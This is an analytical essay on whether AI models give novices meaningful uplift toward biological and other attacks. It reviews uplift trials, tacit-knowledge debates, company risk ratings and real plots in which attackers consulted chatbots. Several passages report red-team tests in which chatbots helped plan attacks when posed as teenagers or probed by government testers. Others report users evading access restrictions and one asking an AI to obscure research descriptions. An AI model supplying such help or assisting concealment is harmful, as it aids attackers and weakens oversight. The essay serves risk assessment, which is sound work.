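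Because attackers copy one another, a method can also stay rare until somebody shows that it works, even if many people could use it and some are willing. This makes rarity weaker evidence that few people are willing. It also suggests that AI could make biological attacks feasible for novices years before any such attack occurred, and that the first well-publicised success would then sharply raise the rate of attempts. Righetti mentions, however, that an unprecedented weapon might attract someone because it would be so shocking.

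Attack counts also understate willingness because policing prevents some attacks. In Western countries, the authorities have recently foiled about two plots for each attack that adults carried out. Counting those plots triples the number of attempts, a small correction when the dispute is over factors of a hundred or a thousand. Fear of arrest may have a larger effect because it stops people from starting, but nobody can count the people it deters.

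Schneier notes that long planning makes an arrest more likely, and lone attackers often give themselves away. In two studies that Righetti cites, between a fifth and a quarter of them had told somebody specific details of their plans. In another, though, lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. Righetti cautions that it is unclear how much illegal activity they engaged in during that time.

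### What failed attempts reveal

Failed attempts help separate the two explanations, because someone who tries and fails is willing but not able. Righetti cites a University of Maryland database from 2024 that lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which ten succeeded. Ability was therefore a barrier for most of those who tried. But if all 48 had succeeded, there would have been only about five times as many successes, and any larger increase would have had to come from people who never tried.

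Obtaining a biological agent is much easier than causing an epidemic. Terrorists have never caused an epidemic, so the past gives no such limit on how much an increase in ability could add. There are 13 recorded cases, over about 30 years, of people pursuing agents other than toxins. If each had ended in an epidemic, the world would have had one every two or three years. Most of those people did not aim to cause an epidemic, but the figure shows that a few willing people could do enormous harm if ability were no obstacle.

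Both explanations can also apply to the same person, since someone who expects to fail may never try. In that case, the number of failed attempts understates how many people would try if attacks were easier.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How hard it is to make a biological weapon depends largely on tacit knowledge. Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals for the Golden Gate Institute for AI and reports in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that biological weapons are rare partly because they are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. Olvera's article *Tacit Knowledge* focuses on the difficulty. Written instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades, but Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly while someone experienced supervises.

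Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that tacit knowledge is a barrier even for governments. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), a study of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, found that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. A more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive instructions for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia but still took five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of testing.

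Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such failures by how knowledge is spread across individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of and can pass on only by working side by side with someone. Teams know things that no single member knows, and this knowledge tends to disappear when they separate. Organisations have habits that help or hinder learning, and secrecy usually hinders it. One person working alone cannot have both the individual skills and what teams and organisations provide.

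If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, an AI tutor helps a novice less than it appears to, because novices cannot tell good advice from bad, and even perfect advice does not give them the skill to carry it out or adapt it to local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that since the 1980s people have expected each new biological technology to make expertise unnecessary, and that most assessments cover only the first stage of making a weapon.

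In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier to attacks gives a false sense of security. Their main example is Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught himself the chemistry for the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, explains that Breivik relied heavily on online sources and had to solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider Breivik's work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

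They then break technical success down into elements that someone could describe in words. They talked with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for a laboratory task relevant to making dangerous viruses. Nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory, so the conversations don't show whether a novice could use it. An earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), calls for better tests of AI models but warns that it may already be too late for such tests to make much difference.

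Part of the dispute is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as what people cannot easily put into words. By that definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody describes it, so the barrier shrinks as descriptions improve. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words but argues that much of the rest exists only in practice. Laboratory trials can show how far a novice gets with good descriptions, which matters more than what the remaining knowledge is called.

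Breivik's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is a single success, and many self-taught bomb-makers fail. Even Shahzad, who had trained with militants in Pakistan, built a bomb that did not explode. Biology is also harder than chemistry in one respect. As Olvera points out, a trace of contamination usually does little harm in chemistry but can multiply in a living culture. Breivik's bomb also killed only eight of his 77 victims, and he shot most of the others. The case does show that one determined person can learn a difficult technical skill without a teacher, which some versions of the tacit knowledge argument would rule out.

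The Soviet evidence also has limits. The factories were trying to make weapons in bulk for military use, but a contagious disease spreads by itself, so a loner trying to start an outbreak could skip some of the stages at which the factories failed. Righetti also reports the objection that many of the standard case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since. One reader of Olvera's article, who had worked with DNA, called its account of the difficulty a slight exaggeration and blamed Aum Shinrikyo's failure on "freakish incompetence".

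Experts disagree widely about who could make a known virus. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make one outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could do it with online resources and courses. In a separate exercise, 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance. Many of Righetti's interviewees also said that no single step would stop every attempt. Several imperfect barriers work together, so an AI system that removed one would make attacks easier but leave the others in place.

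No one in this dispute has to think the barrier is permanent. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise transferable.

### How much an empty record can prove

Suppose that none of the people able to start an epidemic has ever tried. How strongly this suggests that such people are harmless depends on how many of them there have been and how long they have had that ability.

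One person who is able to attack for one year counts as one person-year. If the attempt rate is r, the expected number of attempts in n person-years is rn, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would have been a better than 95% chance of at least one attempt. The figure is known as the 95% upper bound:

upper bound on the attempt rate ≈ 3/n

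Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could make a suitable virus and avoid being stopped. If 90,000 people had been able to do so for 20 years and none had tried, n would be 1.8 million and the upper bound would be about 1.7 attempts per million people per year. Righetti estimates that 981,000 people would be able to with AI coaching in both laboratory work and planning. Twenty years without an attempt would therefore be compatible with more than one attempt a year in the future.

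| True attempt rate per million per year | Chance of no attempts in 1.8 million person-years | Attempts if a million people are able |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.8% | One in 1,000 years |
| 0.03 | 95% | One in 33 years |
| 0.3 | 58% | One in 3 years |
| 1.7 | 5% | 1.7 a year |
| 10 | Almost zero | 10 a year |

A record with no attempts rules out the bottom row and makes the row above it unlikely. It barely distinguishes between the top two rows, although one implies thirty times as many attempts as the other. It would take 333 years without an attempt by the 90,000 to show, with the same confidence, that a million able people would make fewer than one attempt a decade.

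The bound is also less certain than the calculation suggests. Righetti's 90% range for the number of able people is 23,000 to 405,000, which would put the bound anywhere from 6.5 down to 0.4 per million. If half of all attempts never came to light, the bound would double. An epidemic would be much harder to miss than an attempt, but in the GovAI model a released virus has only a one-in-five chance of causing one. If we knew only that no epidemic had occurred, the bound would therefore be about 8 attempts per million people per year.

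Mass shootings are easy enough that hundreds of millions of people have been able to commit one for decades, so researchers can estimate their rate quite precisely. But starting an epidemic is a different act, and applying the rate to it requires a guess about how many people would choose one over the other.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet on a related question. On the Long Bets website, Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker bet against this in 2017. Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* gives the stake as $400, and the winnings were to go to charity.

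Rees argued mainly that many people would be able to attack. In a justification that the science writer Matt Ridley reproduces, Rees wrote that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would have the capability to cause a biological disaster, including "individual weirdos" with the outlook of people who design computer viruses. Pinker replied that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that even fewer also have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. Pinker's estimate thus relies on both low willingness and low ability. AI that supplied knowledge and skill would increase the fraction of willing people who are able, even if it did nothing for discipline.

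COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Rees and Pinker explain in a joint account, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), that most experts in January 2021 believed the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a Wuhan laboratory.

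In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Fewer than two did, so the Metaculus question they used to decide the bet, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved to "no" and Pinker won. But Pinker (2024) agreed in *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, that winning "does not resolve the scientific question", and he told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Ridley thinks that Rees deserved to win.

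Even a confirmed leak would be little evidence of whether people are willing to attack, since it would have been an accident by skilled researchers who meant no harm. The joint account describes the real nightmare as a "deranged loner with biotech expertise" who does not care who becomes infected. Pinker thinks this is unlikely, because single individuals rarely pull off great technical feats and complex plots tend to go wrong. Rees answers that one success would be too many. Four years were too few to settle that disagreement, because even if deliberate attacks with a million casualties happened once a decade on average, about two-thirds of four-year periods would still pass without one.

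## How much AI raises what a novice can do

Part of Pinker's case against Rees was that few people have the knowledge and skill to engineer a dangerous germ. Researchers can test whether AI supplies both by giving novices a task and letting only some use AI.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure uplift by recruiting people without expertise and dividing them into two groups, preferably at random. The control group can use the ordinary internet, including search engines, scientific papers, forums and videos. The other group can also use one or more AI models. Everyone gets the same task and time limit, and assessors score the results without knowing who had access to AI. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their scores is the uplift.

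The meaning of a trial's result depends on what the control group may use. Comparing AI with the internet shows how much AI adds to what anyone could already look up, while comparing two models shows only which one helps more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase doesn't specify a study's design or what it measured. In that paper, "uplift" can also mean a gain in ordinary work, with no danger implied. Researchers who study misuse often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its knowledge separately from its refusals. An attacker using the public version should get less help if the safeguards work.

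In some trials novices write a plan, in others they solve problems at a computer, and in a few they work in a laboratory. A written plan is the weakest evidence, because nobody carries it out. Experts have to guess whether it would work, and a plan can look good despite a mistake that would make it fail. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well AI models design laboratory procedures, found that a failed answer typically reads as a complete and well-reasoned plan, with mistakes that only someone who already knows the experiment would notice. In a laboratory trial, researchers can see whether the cells grow, but the tasks have to be harmless substitutes for the work that a real attacker would do.

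### Plans and computer tasks

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research on AI and biological risk and found much of it speculative or weak in method. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. In a RAND experiment with models from the summer of 2023, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and those with AI did not produce significantly better plans than those without.

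Newer models produced a different result. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. (LLMs are large language models, the AI behind chatbots.) Biodefence experts marked the plans. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, while those with only internet access scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53 before rounding. The AI users made far fewer critical failures (mistakes at essential steps), but every participant made some.

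*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials of this kind typically had only eight to ten participants. Its own study, by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 57 novices answer difficult biology questions and solve design problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's main result is given as "4.16 times more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats that wording, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates.

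Novices with AI answered 41% of practical questions about dangerous pathogens correctly, compared with 10% for novices without it and 31% for experts without it. The experts had at most half an hour for each question. About 90% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

AI showed no benefit on one long virology task, where the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the research paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed the difficult part, finding the right source. Errors in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task. Still, the result suggests that AI helps less once somebody has the right document.

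The largest planning trial found less uplift in biology than Anthropic did. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, included the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, usually playing a lone attacker with $7,500 who hoped to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

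Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if AI improved some measure of the plans by at least a tenth of its scale, and the improvement was statistically significant and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. Only the improvement in the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans improved least. The standard is strict, so AI may still have improved the biological plans by a smaller amount. The experts judged the model's instruction at least as good as a specialist teacher's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, so a model can teach well and still add little to what a determined person finds online.

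### Laboratory trials

The first laboratory trials were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. The participants without AI did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a harder task at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that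 large in favour of the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the ChatGPT group had succeeded. The paper's figures for the internet-only group are inconsistent, and put its total at either two or three.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so these success rates overstate what novices can do alone. In an early version of the trial, an AI model that could talk and watch video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

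The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had a goal for each task but no teacher or written procedure. The three main tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the novices, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

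Four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Both groups did worse than almost anyone had expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

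AI helped more with parts of the work. Of the people with AI, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of those without, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the stage. The exception was completing the DNA task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

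In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. The laboratory was fully equipped, the materials were in stock, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The organisers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. By contrast, in Righetti's model, about half of the would-be attackers who last one month give up by the end of the second. But real attackers could study at home, ask other people for help and keep going for longer than eight weeks.

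### Why better plans did not become better experiments

AI more than doubled the marks for written plans in Anthropic's trial and more than tripled accuracy in Zhang's, but it produced no measurable increase in the number of people who finished Active Site's laboratory tasks. This was partly because novices lacked practical skill and partly because some of them were following bad advice.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the participants' chats and notebooks. Before starting the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which seemed to show that most had failed at the lab work.

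But many had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a workable method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That figure may overstate the group's practical skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, about half of those who requested materials had no chance of success in their final attempt, regardless of their laboratory skill.

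A single bad step can cancel many small improvements. Suppose that a task has ten steps and a novice has a 70% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all ten is 2.8%. If AI raised every step to 80%, the chance of finishing would almost quadruple, to 10.7%. But if AI raised nine steps to 80% and its bad advice lowered the tenth to 20%, the chance of finishing would be 2.7%, slightly less than without AI. The Active Site results look much like this, with improvement at nearly every stage but not in the number of novices who finished.

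Novices also failed to make full use of the models. In Zhang's study, models alone often did better than novices who used them. On general molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching it. People who used AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

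*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues did not find that earlier experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells, but their trial was unlikely to detect such an effect because almost all the participants were beginners. If the suggestion is right, the science graduates in Righetti's model matter more than people with no scientific education.

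Lack of practical skill was still a barrier, though a lower one than expected for some tasks. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had thought would be hard without a teacher. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that laboratory inexperience is a weak defence against misuse.

These obstacles will shrink at different speeds. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better than mid-2025 models did. Using AI well takes practice, which the public is getting. Better chatbots help less with manual skill. Wrong advice accounted for many of the failures in the DNA task, so a repeat of the trial with current models would probably find more uplift, though nobody can tell from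 the old data how much more.

All the laboratory results above come from models released by August 2025. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial proposes a new trial every six months. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up, and four leading models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the written tests that companies use to check what their models know about biology.

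Peppin and colleagues were right that the early studies were too weak to show a danger. The best laboratory trial since then suggests that their conclusion about the models of 2024 also held, at least for novices, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Models' lack of biological knowledge is no longer a reason for reassurance, even for models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 such models on practical questions about human pathogens. All scored between 48% and 61%, while the typical expert scored no more than 31%.

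### What an average score hides

Expected harm depends on how many people complete the whole task, which an average score may not reflect. Claude Opus 4 more than doubled the average score in Anthropic's planning trial, but every plan still contained critical failures. If a single such failure would have ruined a real attempt, none of the plans would have worked, with or without AI.

Here are two invented trials, with 100 people in each group and a score that reaches 100 only for those who finish.

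| Effect of AI | Average score without AI | Average score with AI | Finishers without AI | Finishers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone gets further, but nobody else finishes | 25 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Two more people finish, and the rest gain nothing | 25 | 26.5 | 1 | 3 |

In the top row, the average doubles but the number of capable attackers stays the same. That number triples in the bottom row, with a gain of 1.5 points that most researchers would dismiss as noise.

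An average probability of success would not have this flaw, because the expected number of successes is the sum of everyone's individual probabilities. Gupta and colleagues asked experts for such probabilities, and the more sceptical of their two panels put the average chance of mass casualties from biological plans made with AI at 2.6%. This is the right kind of number for estimating harm, but the experts guessed it from reading plans, and the laboratory trials show how much can go wrong after a plan is written.

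In Reflection AI's own trial, one person's score largely determined a group's average. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new model, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Experts gave 17 of the 20 plans a zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

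The trial had no internet-only group for comparison, so it cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. The typical participant made no progress, but the one who scored 56 matters for estimating expected harm. That person may have been unusually able, used the model unusually well or been lucky, and a group of ten is too small to tell which.

Even the Active Site trial was too small to measure rare successes. If AI enabled one novice in a thousand to finish a task that none could finish without it, a trial with 77 AI users would have no finishers 93% of the time. Among a million novices, the same rate would mean a thousand people who could finish the task only with AI. Researchers can address this by recruiting far more people, by studying the best performers closely, or by measuring progress through each step and calculating how the steps combine.

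A large uplift in a trial would not mean an equally large increase in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift.

### Where companies place their models

Companies have to decide how to treat their models before evidence of this quality is available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. It did not claim to have shown that the model could do so. Anthropic now treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as past its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but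 not past the separate threshold for novel weapons.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to get known weapons as "very low but not negligible", a judgement that takes the models' safeguards into account. The rating covered both Claude Opus 4.6, which had the stronger safeguards, and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model without them. A model can therefore be dangerous in a trial with its safeguards removed and still add little risk in public use, as long as the safeguards hold.

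OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave GPT-5 the same rating the following month. Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally not complete or detailed enough to give low- and medium-resourced attackers significant help. The companies use different thresholds, so these ratings do not show that one company's model was more dangerous than another's.

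In response to its trial, Amazon retrained its model and updated its filters, and it reports that the model then no longer exceeded the threshold for radiological weapons. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as adding little to the danger from comparable models already available for download. Under that definition, each new open model can get a low rating even if all of them give novices substantial help.

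Beam refused 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm in one test, the second-highest rate among the 13 models compared. Most of the others refused far less often. METR's proposal for regular trials depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. A company can do this for a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

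## Attackers who have used AI since 2025

Controlled trials measure what AI could do for an attacker. Since 2025, investigators have learned that some people who planned or carried out real attacks had consulted chatbots first. Establishing whether the chatbots made any difference is much harder.

### Use, uplift and added harm

An attacker uses AI by asking it for help, but that help is uplift only if it improves on what was available without AI. Added harm means the deaths, injuries and losses that would not have happened without AI.

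Suppose, with invented numbers, that plotters consult a chatbot in 40 of a year's 100 plots. In 30 of those, they could have found the same help as quickly with a search engine. In the other ten, AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, which produces one extra attack on average. If a successful attack kills two people, AI has added two deaths, although a newspaper could truthfully report that it featured in 40% of plots.

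The number of plots involving AI would rise even if chatbots gave plotters no help, because more people now use chatbots for all kinds of tasks. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes rapid growth in such cases, but it opens with how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users. If the share of the population using chatbots doubles, the share of plotters using them should roughly double too.

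AI can also add harm without teaching anybody a skill. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely, angry person might make them more likely to attack, or keep them working on a plan they would otherwise have dropped. In the formula for expected harm, that would raise the attempt rate or perseverance, not the number of people able to attack. AI can also reduce harm by giving bad advice or leaving a record that leads police to a plotter.

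### Plots in Europe and North America

The most systematic count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (October 2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters had help from AI chatbots. It focuses on the preparation and execution of violence and excludes propaganda, for which many extremists already use AI. It counts "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025.

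Either figure means about six plots a year across two continents. By comparison, PERIL's tracker of nihilistic violence lists 69 plots and attacks in 2026 up to mid-November. The two counts use different definitions, but this rough comparison suggests that plots with a known link to chatbots are a small minority. The true number of plots linked to chatbots could be much higher, because police do not always examine a suspect's chatbot history or publish what they find.

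Some of the evidence is also thin. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack motivated by extremist beliefs. They allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but have released few details. Even if the allegation is true, nobody can say whether he would have carried out the attack or whether AI would have made it deadlier.

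Completed attacks are easier to assess. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes three of the four in this table, and an FBI affidavit describes the other, the Palm Springs bombing.

| Attack | Attacker | Use of AI | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Serving American soldier | Sought guidance on explosives and avoiding the police | Seven injured |
| Fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Man of 25 | Researched explosives | Four injured |
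| School in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Pupil of 16 | Refined a manifesto and a plan | Three injured |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Shooter of 18 | Subject of a lawsuit | Eight killed, at least 25 injured |

All four attackers used explosives, a knife or guns, as lone attackers did before chatbots existed. None of the victims died in the three attacks where AI use is best documented.

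The Las Vegas attacker, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel, was a member of the US Army's Special Forces, so he was not the kind of unskilled attacker the argument is about. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. If so, the uplift was probably small.

The Palm Springs bomber, who died in the explosion, fits the argument better because he was a civilian with a private ideology, and a federal court affidavit describes records of his questions to an AI chat program. But he also had human help, according to prosecutors, who accused another man of sending him large amounts of material for the bomb. His case is among the more plausible examples of uplift, although he might have found the same information elsewhere.

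The Finnish pupil spent months working on his plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three girls at his school. Stabbing people takes no technical knowledge, so AI cannot have removed a skill barrier. If it contributed, it more likely helped him justify the attack to himself and stay committed to it. Righetti's model leaves out this possibility.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting was by far the deadliest of the four, and AI's role in it is the least certain. The family of a badly wounded child has sued OpenAI over what it alleges ChatGPT provided to the shooter. According to *Killer Apps*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT as linked to potential violence. The company banned the account months before the shooting but did not alert the police. If the ban held, the shooter did not need ChatGPT in the final months,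 though earlier conversations could still have had an effect.

These attackers made limited use of what chatbots can provide. For the same report, the Center and CNN posed as teenagers planning violence and asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons, and most of the chatbots helped. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against extremists' use of the internet, put terrorism-related requests to 27 AI models and judged that a third of them gave answers helpful to terrorists. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the agency's testers could get four leading chatbots to help plan feasible attacks. It said the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

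### Organised groups

Groups as well as lone attackers have used AI. An explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed more than a dozen people in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The attack killed more people than any of the four in the table, but the suspects were a network that included several doctors, so they already had the advantages of education and numbers before using a chatbot.

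The fullest account of an organisation's use of AI comes from a study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University. The study, published in July 2026, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, according to *The Handler Was the App*, a newsletter by the commentator dexteringram. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes AI as part of Boko Haram's combat and daily operations. The ICCT notes that jihadist groups also give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

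One story from the interviews shows what an organisation adds to a chatbot's advice. Before an attack on a base, a fighter asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump across trenches, and it gave him instructions. Mechanics then tuned the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches and jumped until they stopped falling in. A lone attacker with the same instructions would have lacked the group's mechanics, time and practice.

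According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Juelich found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some of the former members said it had previously considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. The interviews are good evidence that the group used AI, but weaker evidence that AI made it more capable. They rely on the memories of people who have left, and an armed group that has fought for well over a decade could have improved without AI.

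### The scientists in Anthropic's report

The companies that run AI models should be among the first to notice if untrained people were using them to work on biological weapons. Anthropic published five biological cases in September 2026 and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. All five involved "working scientists" in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, and most had links to state institutions or state-funded research.

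The first case began when Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, and a military institute was to carry it out. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu in mammals. In the third, someone used Claude to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus. The last two concerned venoms and toxins, which can be used to develop painkillers as well as poisons.

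Anthropic does not assert that any of these people intended harm. The same research can lead to vaccines or to weapons, and the people doing it may not know what it is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. There were reasons for suspicion. One user asked Claude to keep descriptions of the proteins under study vague in progress reports, and all the users had evaded restrictions on access, though people in a country that Anthropic does not serve have to do that to use Claude for anything, including harmless research.

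Anthropic describes its models' help with the bird flu research as mainly clerical, because filters had confined the researcher to the company's weakest models. Writing a grant application in an hour saved a lot of time, but the applicant already had access to a specialised laboratory. In these examples, AI made skilled people faster, but the argument about low-resource attackers depends on AI making unskilled people capable.

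The absence of untrained loners from the five cases is only weak evidence that they are not trying. Anthropic remarks that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and a novice who openly asked for help with a known weapon would probably run into a filter, since the filters exist mainly to stop such requests. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so it would be less likely to include a blocked request. It also searched 30 days of activity by users associated with state institutions for further examples, but that search would not find an untrained loner.

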